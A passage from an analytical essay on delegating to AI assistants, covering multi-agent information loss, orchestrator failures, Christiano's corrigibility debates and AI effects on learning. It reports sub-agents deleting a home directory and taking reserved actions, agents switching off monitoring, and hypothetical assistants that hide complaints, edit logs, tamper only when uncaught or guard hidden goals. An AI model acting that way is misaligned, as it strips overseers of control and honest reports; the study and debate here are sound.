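| Nothing | Each acts when its own news is good | $50 |
| The ordering assistant reports on the supplier | It orders when the supplier is ready. The other advertises only if demand is good too. | $75 |
| Each reports to the other | Both act only when all the news is good | $100 |

Half the possible profit is lost when the two don't communicate, even though neither would gain by hiding information or slacking. A bonus wouldn't recover the loss, but sending messages would, and each message is worth sending if it costs less than $25.

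*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that differences in information are not a problem by themselves, because agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully. But the table shows that an agent must also report the right information in time to whoever needs it.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of language models on problems in law, finance, medicine and software, where the correct answer depends on a small set of facts and every agent in a team gets the same payoff. In one problem, the team must work out a payroll tax that depends partly on a $5,012 payment to one worker. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in longer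 documents. Training that rewarded only the final decision changed who spoke and what they said, and it improved the teams' decisions.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied where such conversations go wrong by giving each model in a pair half of a puzzle that one model could solve with both halves. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half their success when working in pairs. In the failed conversations, the models tended to make up facts that neither had been given, fail to ask for what they lacked, fail to combine the two halves, and accept an answer without working it out again. Adding a sentence about each fault to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss.

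A conflict of interest can make the problem worse. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can pay to discover a danger that threatens only its partner. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when its own share of the benefit was just above the price and never paid when its share was just below, even though paying would still have helped the team overall. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. Incentives may therefore strongly affect one model and barely affect another, but both still need to tell their partners what they found.

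### What is lost along a chain

A message can also pass through several hands. Oliver Williamson modelled this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Each layer of managers passes on only part of what the top intended, because they misunderstand some of it, summarise it, or pursue aims of their own. If each layer keeps a fraction α of the intent, then

share of the intent left after n layers = αⁿ

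| Share kept at each layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Firms add layers anyway because each one lets them direct more people. If every manager has five subordinates, four layers reach 5⁴ = 625 workers. At α = 0.9, those workers do as much of what the owner wants as 410 perfectly directed workers would, far more than she could get from five. But the managers' salaries grow as well, and the share of work that serves her keeps falling, so at some size another layer would cost more than it brings in. Williamson used this to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

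*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that delegate to one another. If each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is hypothetical, and the formula assumes that every handoff loses the same share of intent and that nobody restores any of it.

When agents only have to copy a message, it is wrong to assume that every handoff loses the same share of information. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass a work brief containing twelve facts through six handoffs, each seeing only the previous version. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six. In the worst of the five message formats, the model lost 2.7% in the first rewrite and almost nothing afterwards. If that loss had repeated at every handoff, only 85% would have been left. A much smaller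 model ended with 61% to 82%, depending on the format. Copying also preserved mistakes. When Zeng planted a wrong name in the small model's messages, it survived the remaining three handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases.

When agents delegate, though, each one usually has to turn what it receives into something else, such as a plan into tasks, rather than copy it. Zeng cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that turned a technical report into an advertisement, which often drifted from the report's meaning. The paper suggests this happened because the later agents never saw the report and so couldn't check against it.

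### Agents that instruct other agents

Many AI products now have an orchestrator, a model that divides a request into tasks and hands them to other models, called sub-agents. The orchestrator is the user's agent and the sub-agents' principal. A sub-agent can follow a narrow instruction from the orchestrator perfectly and still produce work that doesn't meet the user's needs.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who listed five titles and asked when each came out. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told a sub-agent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met", and the sub-agent correctly answered 2015. All five titles were books, which was a clue to what the user meant, but the sub-agent saw only that one title.

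In another case, GPT-5 asked a sub-agent for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. The right answer, a 2026 novel, appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results. The sub-agent had no way of knowing that the user wanted the novel, and it guessed 1913.

Across four question sets and four models, a single agent that did its own searching got 75% right on facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, while orchestrators with sub-agents got 64% to 66%. On older facts the difference was at most three points, probably because an orchestrator that already knows a book can describe it correctly. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

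An orchestrator can also fail to pass on information that a sub-agent needs. In 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%) in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where models built AI tools for clients, the orchestrator had a detail that the work required but never passed it on. This is a minimum, because the count excludes details that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code.

Limits on what an agent may do are especially easy to lose. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026. A user asked a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. To study the problem, the researchers wrote 600 office tasks in which users want something prepared but reserve certain actions, such as sending a payment, for themselves. They gave the tasks to single agents and to hierarchies with up to three levels of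 supervisors.

| Arrangement | Runs with a reserved action, average of five models |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 19.8% |

This looks like Williamson's compounding, but the cause is different. Deeper hierarchies did not lose the user's limit more often, and over 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, however many levels followed. Extra levels seem to have added agents who could act on an order that had already lost its limit. (They also brought more handoffs and more chances to use tools, so the experiment can't separate these from depth itself.)

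Whether an agent acts on the faulty order depends on the model that receives it. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the limit went missing in 35% to 64% of hierarchical runs, yet Sol took a reserved action in only 1.0% of them on average. When Sol gave the orders and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried them out, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9%. Companies usually mix the two models to save money, and one that tests only the expensive model would miss this higher rate.

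### Where the chain can be repaired

Losses compound when each agent sees only the previous agent's version of the request. If every agent also saw the user's own words, the fourth could keep 0.9 of the intent, in Williamson's terms, instead of 0.66. A request is usually short enough to copy to everyone, though one that contains private information may not be suitable for every sub-agent.

Xu and colleagues tested a related idea by having a separate program compare each pending action with the user's original request. Reserved actions became rarer in every configuration, and task completion fell by only 1.6 points overall. They also tried passing a list of permissions down the chain that each agent could narrow but not widen. This stopped every reserved action, but it relies on the same handoffs in which limits get lost. Agents that couldn't foresee what the work would require narrowed the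 permissions far too much, and in the worst case task completion fell by 36.3 points.

Agents at the bottom of the chain can't check some limits. If the owner forbids refunds that would leave too little cash for the rent, a sub-agent that sees only one complaint can't tell whether its refund is allowed. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, would place the check at the lowest level that has the necessary information, which here means whichever agent can see the bank balance.

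Better reporting from sub-agents has helped less than one might expect. Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report web pages they couldn't open. With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on questions about economic growth rose from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, compared with 89% when it worked alone. Another model did worse with the instruction than without it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes fixed points in long delegation chains where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. Stopping to ask is simpler, and the first handoff seems the best place to do it. The owner could read the orchestrator's list of tasks before any sub-agent starts. By then, most of the losses have already happened, but none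 has done any harm.

### The commander's intent

Armies have long chains of command and unreliable communications, and many give reasons with their orders. In the US Army, a subordinate receives a task, its purpose, and the commander's intent, which is a short statement of what the whole operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends.

The purpose behind a task can reverse what the task requires. Suppose a captain is ordered to take a bridge but finds that the enemy has blown it up. She can no longer carry out the order as given. If the purpose was to get the brigade across the river, she should look for a ford. If it was to keep the enemy from crossing, the bridge no longer needs to be taken, and she should watch for the enemy crossing elsewhere.

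The army expects a subordinate to know the intent of the commander two levels up as well as her own commander's. She can then compare the two and is more likely to notice an error in her commander's restatement. She also learns from the higher intent what the neighbouring units are trying to do, which is most of what an agent responsible for one part of a plan needs to know about the other parts.

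In return, she has to judge whether the situation has really changed or is merely harder than she hoped. She must stay within the limits of the order, since knowing its purpose does not entitle her to use another unit's ammunition or cross into its area. If she departs from the plan, she has to tell her commander and her neighbours as soon as she can, or they will keep relying on her to take a bridge she has stopped trying to take. Before setting out, she also explains to her commander how she means to do the job, so that he can catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct.

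Stating the intent does not ensure that people share it. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, reported in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) on an experiment in which company commanders received their battalion commander's order and then faced unexpected events. Their decisions matched what the battalion commander had wanted only 34% of the time. Some of the other decisions may have been just as good, but a battalion commander who relied on predicting them would often have been wrong. Shattuck recommended that commanders and subordinates talk through examples of what might happen, since subordinates can learn more from these than from a well-written statement of intent.

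The shop owner could write her order in the same way: "Halve the unanswered messages by Friday, so that customers with a problem stay with us. Routine questions can wait. Don't promise refunds above $50 without asking me." An orchestrator could copy those sentences unchanged to every sub-agent. If the assistant finds on Wednesday that it can't both trace the missing parcels and get down to 200 messages, it can tell her that it plans to trace the parcels and miss the message target, which gives her two days to object.

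## Whether instruction-following assistants can serve long-range goals

The shop owner's instruction about Friday's messages covers one week. If she also hopes to hand the business to her daughter in twenty years, about a thousand more weeks lie ahead, and she can't yet write instructions for most of them. She could look for an assistant that plans all twenty years for her, or keep one that helps with whatever comes next and hope that good help each week is enough to reach her goal.

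### Agents that serve the next action

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for the more modest kind of assistant, which he calls an act-based agent. It chooses each action based on the short-term preferences of the person it serves, and has no idea of her distant future to work towards. A developer could train one to do what the person would most approve of, what she would tell it to do, or what she would prefer it to do.

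Christiano points out in *Corrigibility* (2017) that people's short-term preferences go beyond the immediate task. They also want to stay informed, correct an AI's mistakes, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. Suppose a shop owner who hopes to leave her shop to her daughter asks her assistant to set up a new payment service by Monday. She also wants the account in her own name, the password, and a warning about the fees. The assistant can do all of that without knowing about the daughter. Money, information and control will still be useful in twenty years, whether the daughter runs the shop, sells it or turns it into a bakery.

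An act-based agent also has reason to stop when told to, because its owner wants it to stop. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be unsure of her values to do so. Christiano thinks this is safer than an agent that shares her long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If that agent has her values slightly wrong, a correction threatens what it is trying to achieve and puts it in conflict with her.

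Christiano also expects small errors to shrink. An agent that only roughly understands its owner's wishes can still work out that she would like it to understand them better. If each revision halves the error, an agent that misjudges her 8% of the time gets down to 1% after three revisions. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal of its own has a reason to keep that goal and build successors that share it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objects that an agent may accept correction while it is weak and behave differently once it is more intelligent. Christiano grants that learned habits can fail in unfamiliar situations, but thinks the habit of accepting correction would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it might later reconsider.

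Christiano concedes that an act-based agent has only as much foresight as the person it serves. If a business owner doesn't see that a cheap supplier will be bankrupt by spring, she will approve an order from it. His remedy is to give her more help, so that she can consult other assistants and spend several days on a decision that an AI made in seconds.

### A hundred groups competing for influence

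Limited foresight matters more when a person has far-sighted rivals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considers AI systems with their own goals that compete with humanity for control of the future. He supposes that these systems control 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, there are 100 equal competitors, and by symmetry each can expect to end up with 1% of the total, so people together keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor and adds that people could do better still by cooperating to shut the AI down.

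The argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption to treat the competitors as equal. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has one that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that is useful for many goals. The people need an equally good strategy of their own, because copying the AI move by move would leave them one move behind. They also need the ability to carry it out, which includes thinking as well as the AI does, so the argument works only if people have capable AI on their side.

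The act-based assistant also gives the shop owner flexible influence. If the assumption is true, assistants that just keep people in control of growing resources can protect long-range goals that nobody has described to them.

The AI might still have an edge, for instance because it cares more about the distant future than most people do and saves more for it. Christiano thought this would give it a one-time advantage without changing the basic picture. If the AI is k times as effective as each group, its share is k/(99 + k), so a good deal depends on whether the advantage really occurs only once:

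| The AI's advantage | Its final share |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Twice as effective, once | 2% |
| Ten times as effective, once | 9% |
| Its resources grow 10% a year, people's 5%, for 50 years | 9% |
| The same for 100 years | 51% |

The symmetry argument also assumes that the competitors can only divide the future among themselves. If one of them can destroy it, 1% of the resources may be enough to do so, and people who want to live in that future gain little from having the same destructive power.

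### Whether the assistant must carry out mistakes

In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, argued that assistants like Christiano's would themselves give the rival a lasting advantage:

1. People often misjudge what would serve their long-run goals.
2. An assistant that respects their short-term preferences carries out those misjudgements.
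3. A rival AI that pursues its own goals has no such handicap, and can exploit people's errors.
4. So people with these assistants will lose influence to it.

One error Wei Dai had in mind is failing to understand a complicated strategy. People who can't understand the rival's strategy can't adopt it, however good their assistants are.

Christiano rejected premise 2. He used "short-term preference" to mean something like wanting to make money and stay in control of the company that makes it, rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." An assistant serving such a preference is free to choose a better business than cars. The relevant preferences are the person's preferences on reflection, or what she would want after more information and thought. Christiano argued that he could hardly have meant anything else. People often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation,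 so a wish to be in control has to refer to what they would conclude if they understood it.

He did share some of the worry behind premise 1. People may not understand the long-run future or care about it, and AI will give them new ways to ruin it. Some might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai answered that Christiano was now using "short-term" in two senses. When Christiano argued that these assistants were safe, he described very narrow wishes, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. When he argued that they could compete, he described a much broader wish, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Little can go wrong in booking an appointment, but acquiring influence could involve almost anything.

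Christiano replied that the narrow descriptions applied to a step in training, not to the finished assistant. In his scheme, a person working with several AI helpers makes better decisions than she would alone. A new AI learns to imitate the whole team, copies of it become the next helpers, and the cycle repeats. Each new AI only tries to match the team it copies, but after many rounds the result could be far more capable than any person. Both descriptions could therefore be accurate. But the finished assistant may not be as safe as the narrow step, because a person can check an imitation of her own work much more easily than an AI produced after many rounds.

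### Six meanings of "short"

A reader called riceissa tried to clear up the confusion by listing six ways preferences might be short or long. The table applies them to the shop and includes Christiano's answers.

| What varies | Short | Long | What Christiano meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How things go this week | How things go in twenty years | Short |
| What the agent evaluates | The next action | Any plan that would reach a set goal | Short |
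| Reflection | What the owner wants now | What she would want after long thought | Long |
| Search | The agent misses surprising consequences | The agent finds them | Neither. This is a matter of skill. |
| What the agent aims at | "Whatever she wants", even if it guesses wrong about what that is | The particular things she does want | Neither |
| Checking | She can follow the reasoning on her own | She can assess it by a procedure that uses AI helpers | Neither |

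Even the answer about time needs qualification. Another reader objected that an assistant concerned only with the near future would feed people sweets, since they like the taste and refuse them only to protect their later health. Christiano explained that he ranks near-term events by their later consequences, so for him the rows on time and evaluation are almost equivalent. An act-based agent looks for the best next action by the person's own standards, and it gives the distant future only as much weight as that person does.

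Most of the dispute then comes down to reflection and checking. An assistant could go by any of three versions of the owner's preferences:

| What the assistant goes by | Can she predict and correct it? | Can she keep up with a far-sighted rival? |
|---|---|---|
| What she says now | Yes | Only if her own judgement is good |
| What she would approve after checking its reasons with help | Mostly, if the help is honest | Yes, as long as good strategies can be explained |
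| What she would want after unlimited thought | No, because nobody can look up the answer | Yes, if it predicts her correctly |

Wei Dai's objection is sound against an assistant that goes by what the owner says now, but weak against one that correctly predicts her ideal judgement. Christiano's claim of safety is more convincing for the first assistant than for the second. riceissa pointed out that the owner's current views will differ on many things from those she would reach after long thought, so an assistant that serves her later views is likely to make her unhappy now. Christiano thought that if a well-calibrated AI decided to resist correction, it would be right on average. This argument depends heavily on calibration, because an overconfident assistant would also resist, and the owner would see the same behaviour in both cases.

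The middle version keeps a good part of both claims, so it is the most defensible reading of Christiano's proposal. However, it requires the owner to give up any strategy that nobody can explain to her, even with help. How much she loses depends on how many of the best strategies cannot be explained to her.

### A human boss with AI staff

The computer scientists Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that such strategies are worth little in practice. They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. Nobody can be confident about a company's or country's long-term strategy until someone has carried it out.

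In one comparison, a human chief executive runs one firm with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which a person can understand and later check. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only explanation is an enormous tree of possible replies. The board would have to follow that strategy blindly for years to get any benefit.

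Barak and Edelman doubt that the second firm would win, because greater intelligence adds less the further ahead one looks. Powerful computers forecast the next few days of weather far better than simple methods, but beyond a certain point the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to be similarly unpredictable. They argue that for AI to take control from people, every powerful AI in several key fields would need to have long-term goals. Otherwise, people would have short-term AI that is just as good.

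Barak and Edelman also thought long-range planning would be hard to train. If an agent is rewarded only at the end and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of 100-step attempts succeed but only 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do. They therefore expected developers to reward shorter tasks, and training a system on each task separately would do little to encourage long-term goals. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write a faulty test, losing some reward now to collect easy rewards later. Barak and Edelman don't expect this, because training would never have rewarded the system for giving up reward on one task to gain more on a later one.

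Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence is weak. In Swedish army tests, future heads of large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors 1.2. They took this as a sign that intelligence matters less for long-range decisions. But companies don't choose their heads by test scores, and the job requires experience and abilities that such tests don't measure. Edelman later agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point. He also conceded that another of their suggestions, extracting useful short-term parts from a long-term system, would probably be extremely hard.

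The argument from unpredictability also leaves out how small advantages compound. Nobody can say what the kettle market will look like in twenty years, but if two shops start at the same size and one grows 2% more than the other every year, it will be 49% larger by then. An owner with good AI staff could also manage this, since it requires only being slightly better each year, not great foresight. An assistant that is a little worse at ordinary work may therefore be more of a handicap than one that never thinks about the distant future.

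### How separate short jobs could go wrong together

In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on such tasks could postpone the danger considerably. But he thought that systems with short-term goals could still cause a disaster, even if nobody set out to build a long-range planner.

His explanation starts with how people judge an AI's work. A reviewer can read a program and ask for the reasons behind it, or run it and see what happens. As an AI programmer improves, the reviewer can no longer follow every decision, so running its programs becomes more useful. Companies that judge by results will probably get better software, but they will also reward any program that makes the results look good, including one that hides complaints or edits its own logs.

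Many systems could do this at once without any of them having a distant goal. Suppose the shop has one assistant for messages, another for returns and a third that reports to the owner on customer satisfaction. All three score better if bad news doesn't reach her. The third can raise its score by leaving out complaints about the other two, without any agreement among them. If she adds a fourth assistant to check the rest and rewards it for calm weeks, it will also score better when she doesn't hear about problems.

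Eventually some of the tampering will come to light, and developers will train against it. Suppose that out of 100 possible systems, 80 tamper whenever it brings an immediate benefit, 15 never tamper, and 5 are patient, tampering only when they expect never to be caught. Training removes the 80, which raises the share of patient systems from 5% to 25%, and the checks can't distinguish them from the systems that never tamper. Patient systems have to predict what people will discover months later, so a method meant to improve short-term work has favoured longer-term planning. Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this sort if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

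He described another route that he thought more speculative. During training, a system might acquire an arbitrary long-term goal and realise that poor performance would lead developers to change it. It would then do its short tasks well to protect the goal. He gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore a problem that was hurting them. He compared a badly behaved AI to a dishonest employee, whose employer suffers much of the damage and has good reason to prevent it, unlike a polluter whose emissions mostly harm other people. He also thought that even a superhuman AI would struggle to hide its tampering from everyone for years. He found hidden long-term goals plausible, but argued that they would have to appear almost every time to leave people without useful short-term AI.

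The agents that switched off OpenAI's monitoring during routine jobs look like small examples of what Christiano described. OpenAI found and disclosed these cases, which supports Edelman, though other incidents took months to come out. Edelman's comparison with employees is also less reassuring where the employer doesn't suffer the harm. A business owner loses customers if her assistant hides complaints from her, but if it hides a safety fault in a kettle, the people who buy the kettle are the ones mostly at risk.

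### What longer tasks have changed

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers now use it to train agents for long programming jobs, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR measures this progress by an AI's time horizon, which is the amount of human labour the AI can replace with a 50% success rate. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original study, reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study came out, which means they doubled every three and a half months. He warns that the time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, and that the estimates may be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

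Training agents to do long tasks has therefore proved easier than Barak and Edelman's argument suggests, at least in programming, where a computer can check much of the work. But their main distinction still holds. A programming job that would take a person a month ends in a product that somebody can judge, whereas a twenty-year strategy for the shop does not.

But more can happen between checks when tasks are longer. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on a 16-hour task. If it is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, it would have to stop after 2.4 hours' worth to succeed 90% of the time, and after about 14 minutes' worth to succeed 99% of the time. An owner who can tolerate few mistakes therefore needs to check far more often than once every 16 hours' worth of work.

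Some work no longer fits either category. The owner can ask for a ten-year plan today and grade it tomorrow by the profit that another model predicts. The task takes a day, but the assistant is rewarded for thinking a decade ahead. Edelman called a similar case an interesting middle ground, though closer to a long-term agent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on Barak's blog Windows on Theory, still includes loss of control among the families of bad scenarios it reviews, though that alone doesn't show how likely it is.

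### How much error each approach tolerates

If assistants pursue ten-year aims because people tell them to, it matters how accurately they need to have learned what people want. In 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argued that safe instruction-following can tolerate more error than direct pursuit of a long-range goal. He accepts that if a very powerful AI pushes slightly wrong values as far as it can, the result may be worthless to people. But an AI that follows instructions has to make a different, yes-or-no judgment about whether each action follows them.

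He compares this to recognising photographs of cats. A system whose idea of a cat differs slightly from ours will still label most photographs correctly. If it has to produce the most catlike image possible, it will search for the extreme of its own idea, where the difference from ours may be large. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about odd cases of honesty, but most of us would still trust either of them not to forge a signature.

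Carlsmith wants a kind of obedience that applies to the AI's present action. The AI follows an instruction to shut down even though it will then follow no further instructions, because it isn't trying to obey as many as possible over its lifetime. If someone tells it to pursue a ten-year goal, it does so because pursuing the goal is how it follows the instruction. It has no reason to continue once that person cancels the instruction.

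The most serious objection concerns instructions that themselves set long-range goals, such as "make as much money as you can in ten years without breaking the law". An AI searching for profitable plans tends to find ones that are as harmful as the forbidden plans but fall just outside its idea of what is forbidden. Researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour.

Suppose an assistant wrongly accepts 1% of unacceptable plans. In ordinary work it considers only a few plans, most of them harmless, so the error seldom matters. But suppose it searches for the most profitable ten-year plan, and the best 100 are all unacceptable. If its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and so chooses an unacceptable plan. With 1,000 such plans, it is almost certain to choose one. Carlsmith's tolerance for error therefore depends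 on how hard the agent searches as well as on whether it follows instructions.

Carlsmith acknowledges the problem. He adds that if the limit carries too little weight, a large enough profit will override it, and if it carries too much, the assistant will become too cautious to be useful. He hopes to reduce the danger by restricting what the AI can do, naming the worst kinds of misconduct in its instructions, and having other AIs look for loopholes first. These measures suit a shop assistant with a spending limit. The owner can also ask for less, say $20,000 more profit this year from existing products, so that it has no reason to search for extreme plans. (An assistant that treats profit as a means to a healthy shop may leave more of the shop intact, but it still has to know where the owner's limits lie.)

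The measures are less convincing for an AI that can find many more plans than people can check. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange, poorly understood motives in an AI smarter than people, and wants researchers to find an alternative. In an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith wrote that the central difficulty is generalising "without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test whether an AI would refuse a real opportunity to seize control, because they might not be able to undo a failure. They have to infer this from how it behaves when the stakes are lower.

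### What the owner must be able to judge, correct and reverse

A thousand short tasks can add up to a shop worth inheriting only if the owner can judge whether each one left her better placed. She needs evidence that the assistant can't edit, such as bank statements and the courier's own records, rather than a customer survey that the assistant both writes and summarises. The benefit can come later. For example, the assistant might suggest selling kettles at a loss until spring, as long as it says what should improve, by how much and by when. If a strategy can't be tested before its tenth year, she would have to take it on trust, even if it were divided into weekly tasks.

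She also has to find mistakes while she can still correct them. Suppose a slip in each quarter's work takes 1% off the value of the shop. After twenty years, 80 uncorrected slips would leave the shop with 45% of the value it could have had. If she caught and undid nine out of ten, it would have 92%. Mistakes are hard to correct, even in a profitable shop, if only one assistant understands its arrangements, so she must keep the passwords, customer list and supplier agreements in a form that another person or assistant could take over. This also lets her change the goal if her daughter turns out not to want a shop.

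Checking slows things down. If it reduces the shop's growth from 5% to 4% a year, after twenty years the shop will be 17% smaller than it would have been without the checks. That may be worth accepting to stay in charge, but a competitor that skips the checks will keep growing faster. Over a long enough period, this compounding advantage breaks Christiano's symmetry. The owner can narrow the gap by using a separate assistant to read the records and pick out the doubtful cases, provided she doesn't reward it for finding nothing.

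Neither judging nor correcting helps with a step she can't reverse. She can change a price or a page of the website back the next morning, but she can't easily recover the shop's name once she has sold it. She has to decide on such steps beforehand, with enough time to get independent advice. The assistant also has to recognise them when they look routine. If a supplier's order form has a box that commits the shop to buying only from that supplier for ten years, an assistant that places forty orders a month must notice the box, ask her about it, and leave it blank until she answers.

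## When help with each request works against a person's own goals

An assistant can make no mistakes, leave every decision to the person it serves, and still set back her long-term goals, because she may keep asking for things that don't advance them. A student who asks for the answer to a homework problem usually wants to be able to solve the next one alone. A programmer who asks for a fix may also want to understand the code. In these cases, the person's immediate request can conflict with what she wants to be able to do later. Suppose the shop owner wants to learn to read her accounts, but asks her assistant for the profit figure every month. After ten years of correct figures, she still can't tell whether a figure is wrong.

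### What a system learns from impulsive choices

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled this conflict for media platforms. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The platform in the model likewise wants its users to be better off, but it can observe only how long they stay.

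The user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe his visit:

- v is the average value of an item to his considered side.
- W is what the same time would be worth to him elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that his considered side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks his impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item before his considered side has a say.

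Until his considered side has had enough, he gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the items are worth nothing to him and he loses W on each, but he stays until one fails to hook him, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. Therefore:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

gain to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

His considered side foresees all this, and if the gain would be negative, he doesn't visit at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

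| Content | Items viewed | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks him (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| His interest lasts longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Half the items hook him (q = 0.8, p = 1/2) | 6 | 4 |
| Five items in six hook him (q = 0.8, p = 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| Nine items in ten would hook him (q = 0.8, p = 9/10) | 0 | 0 |

The visit doubles in length in both the second and fourth rows, but the user's gain doubles in one and falls to zero in the other. A platform that measures only the length can't distinguish the two cases. If it keeps making its content harder to stop using, its figures improve steadily until the user quits.

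Engagement and welfare rise together when nothing hooks the user and the value per item stays the same, because he then stays longer only if he wants to. They can also rise together, up to a point, when more gripping content is also more valuable. If v rises by 0.8 × p in the example, the gain grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls. But even at p = 0, engagement can rise while welfare falls. Content that holds his interest longer but is worth less per item (q = 0.9, v = 1.2) also keeps him for 10 items, for a gain of only 2.

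Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning should also apply to assistants, which they did not write about, wherever a developer trains an assistant on what users accept, approve or come back for. A student who keeps pasting in problems because the answers come so easily looks like a satisfied customer. The analogy is imperfect because the assistant finishes work she may need done, and because it can ask what she is trying to achieve, whereas the platform in their model can only observe its users' behaviour.

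### What people can do once the help is gone

Researchers can measure this conflict by taking the AI away and testing what people can do alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a field trial that did this in high-school mathematics classes. The trial included nearly a thousand students, according to a summary titled *Generative AI can harm learning*. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third without AI.

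The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, according to the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). On a later exam without AI, students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who never had it. The tutor version largely removed this loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this result as a gain, since the trial did not show that students learned more from the hints than from practising alone.

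Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar code library in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. As Anthropic describes the trial, 52 mostly junior engineers each had 35 minutes to build two features. One group had an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request, and the other worked without AI. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

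Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
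| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the score.

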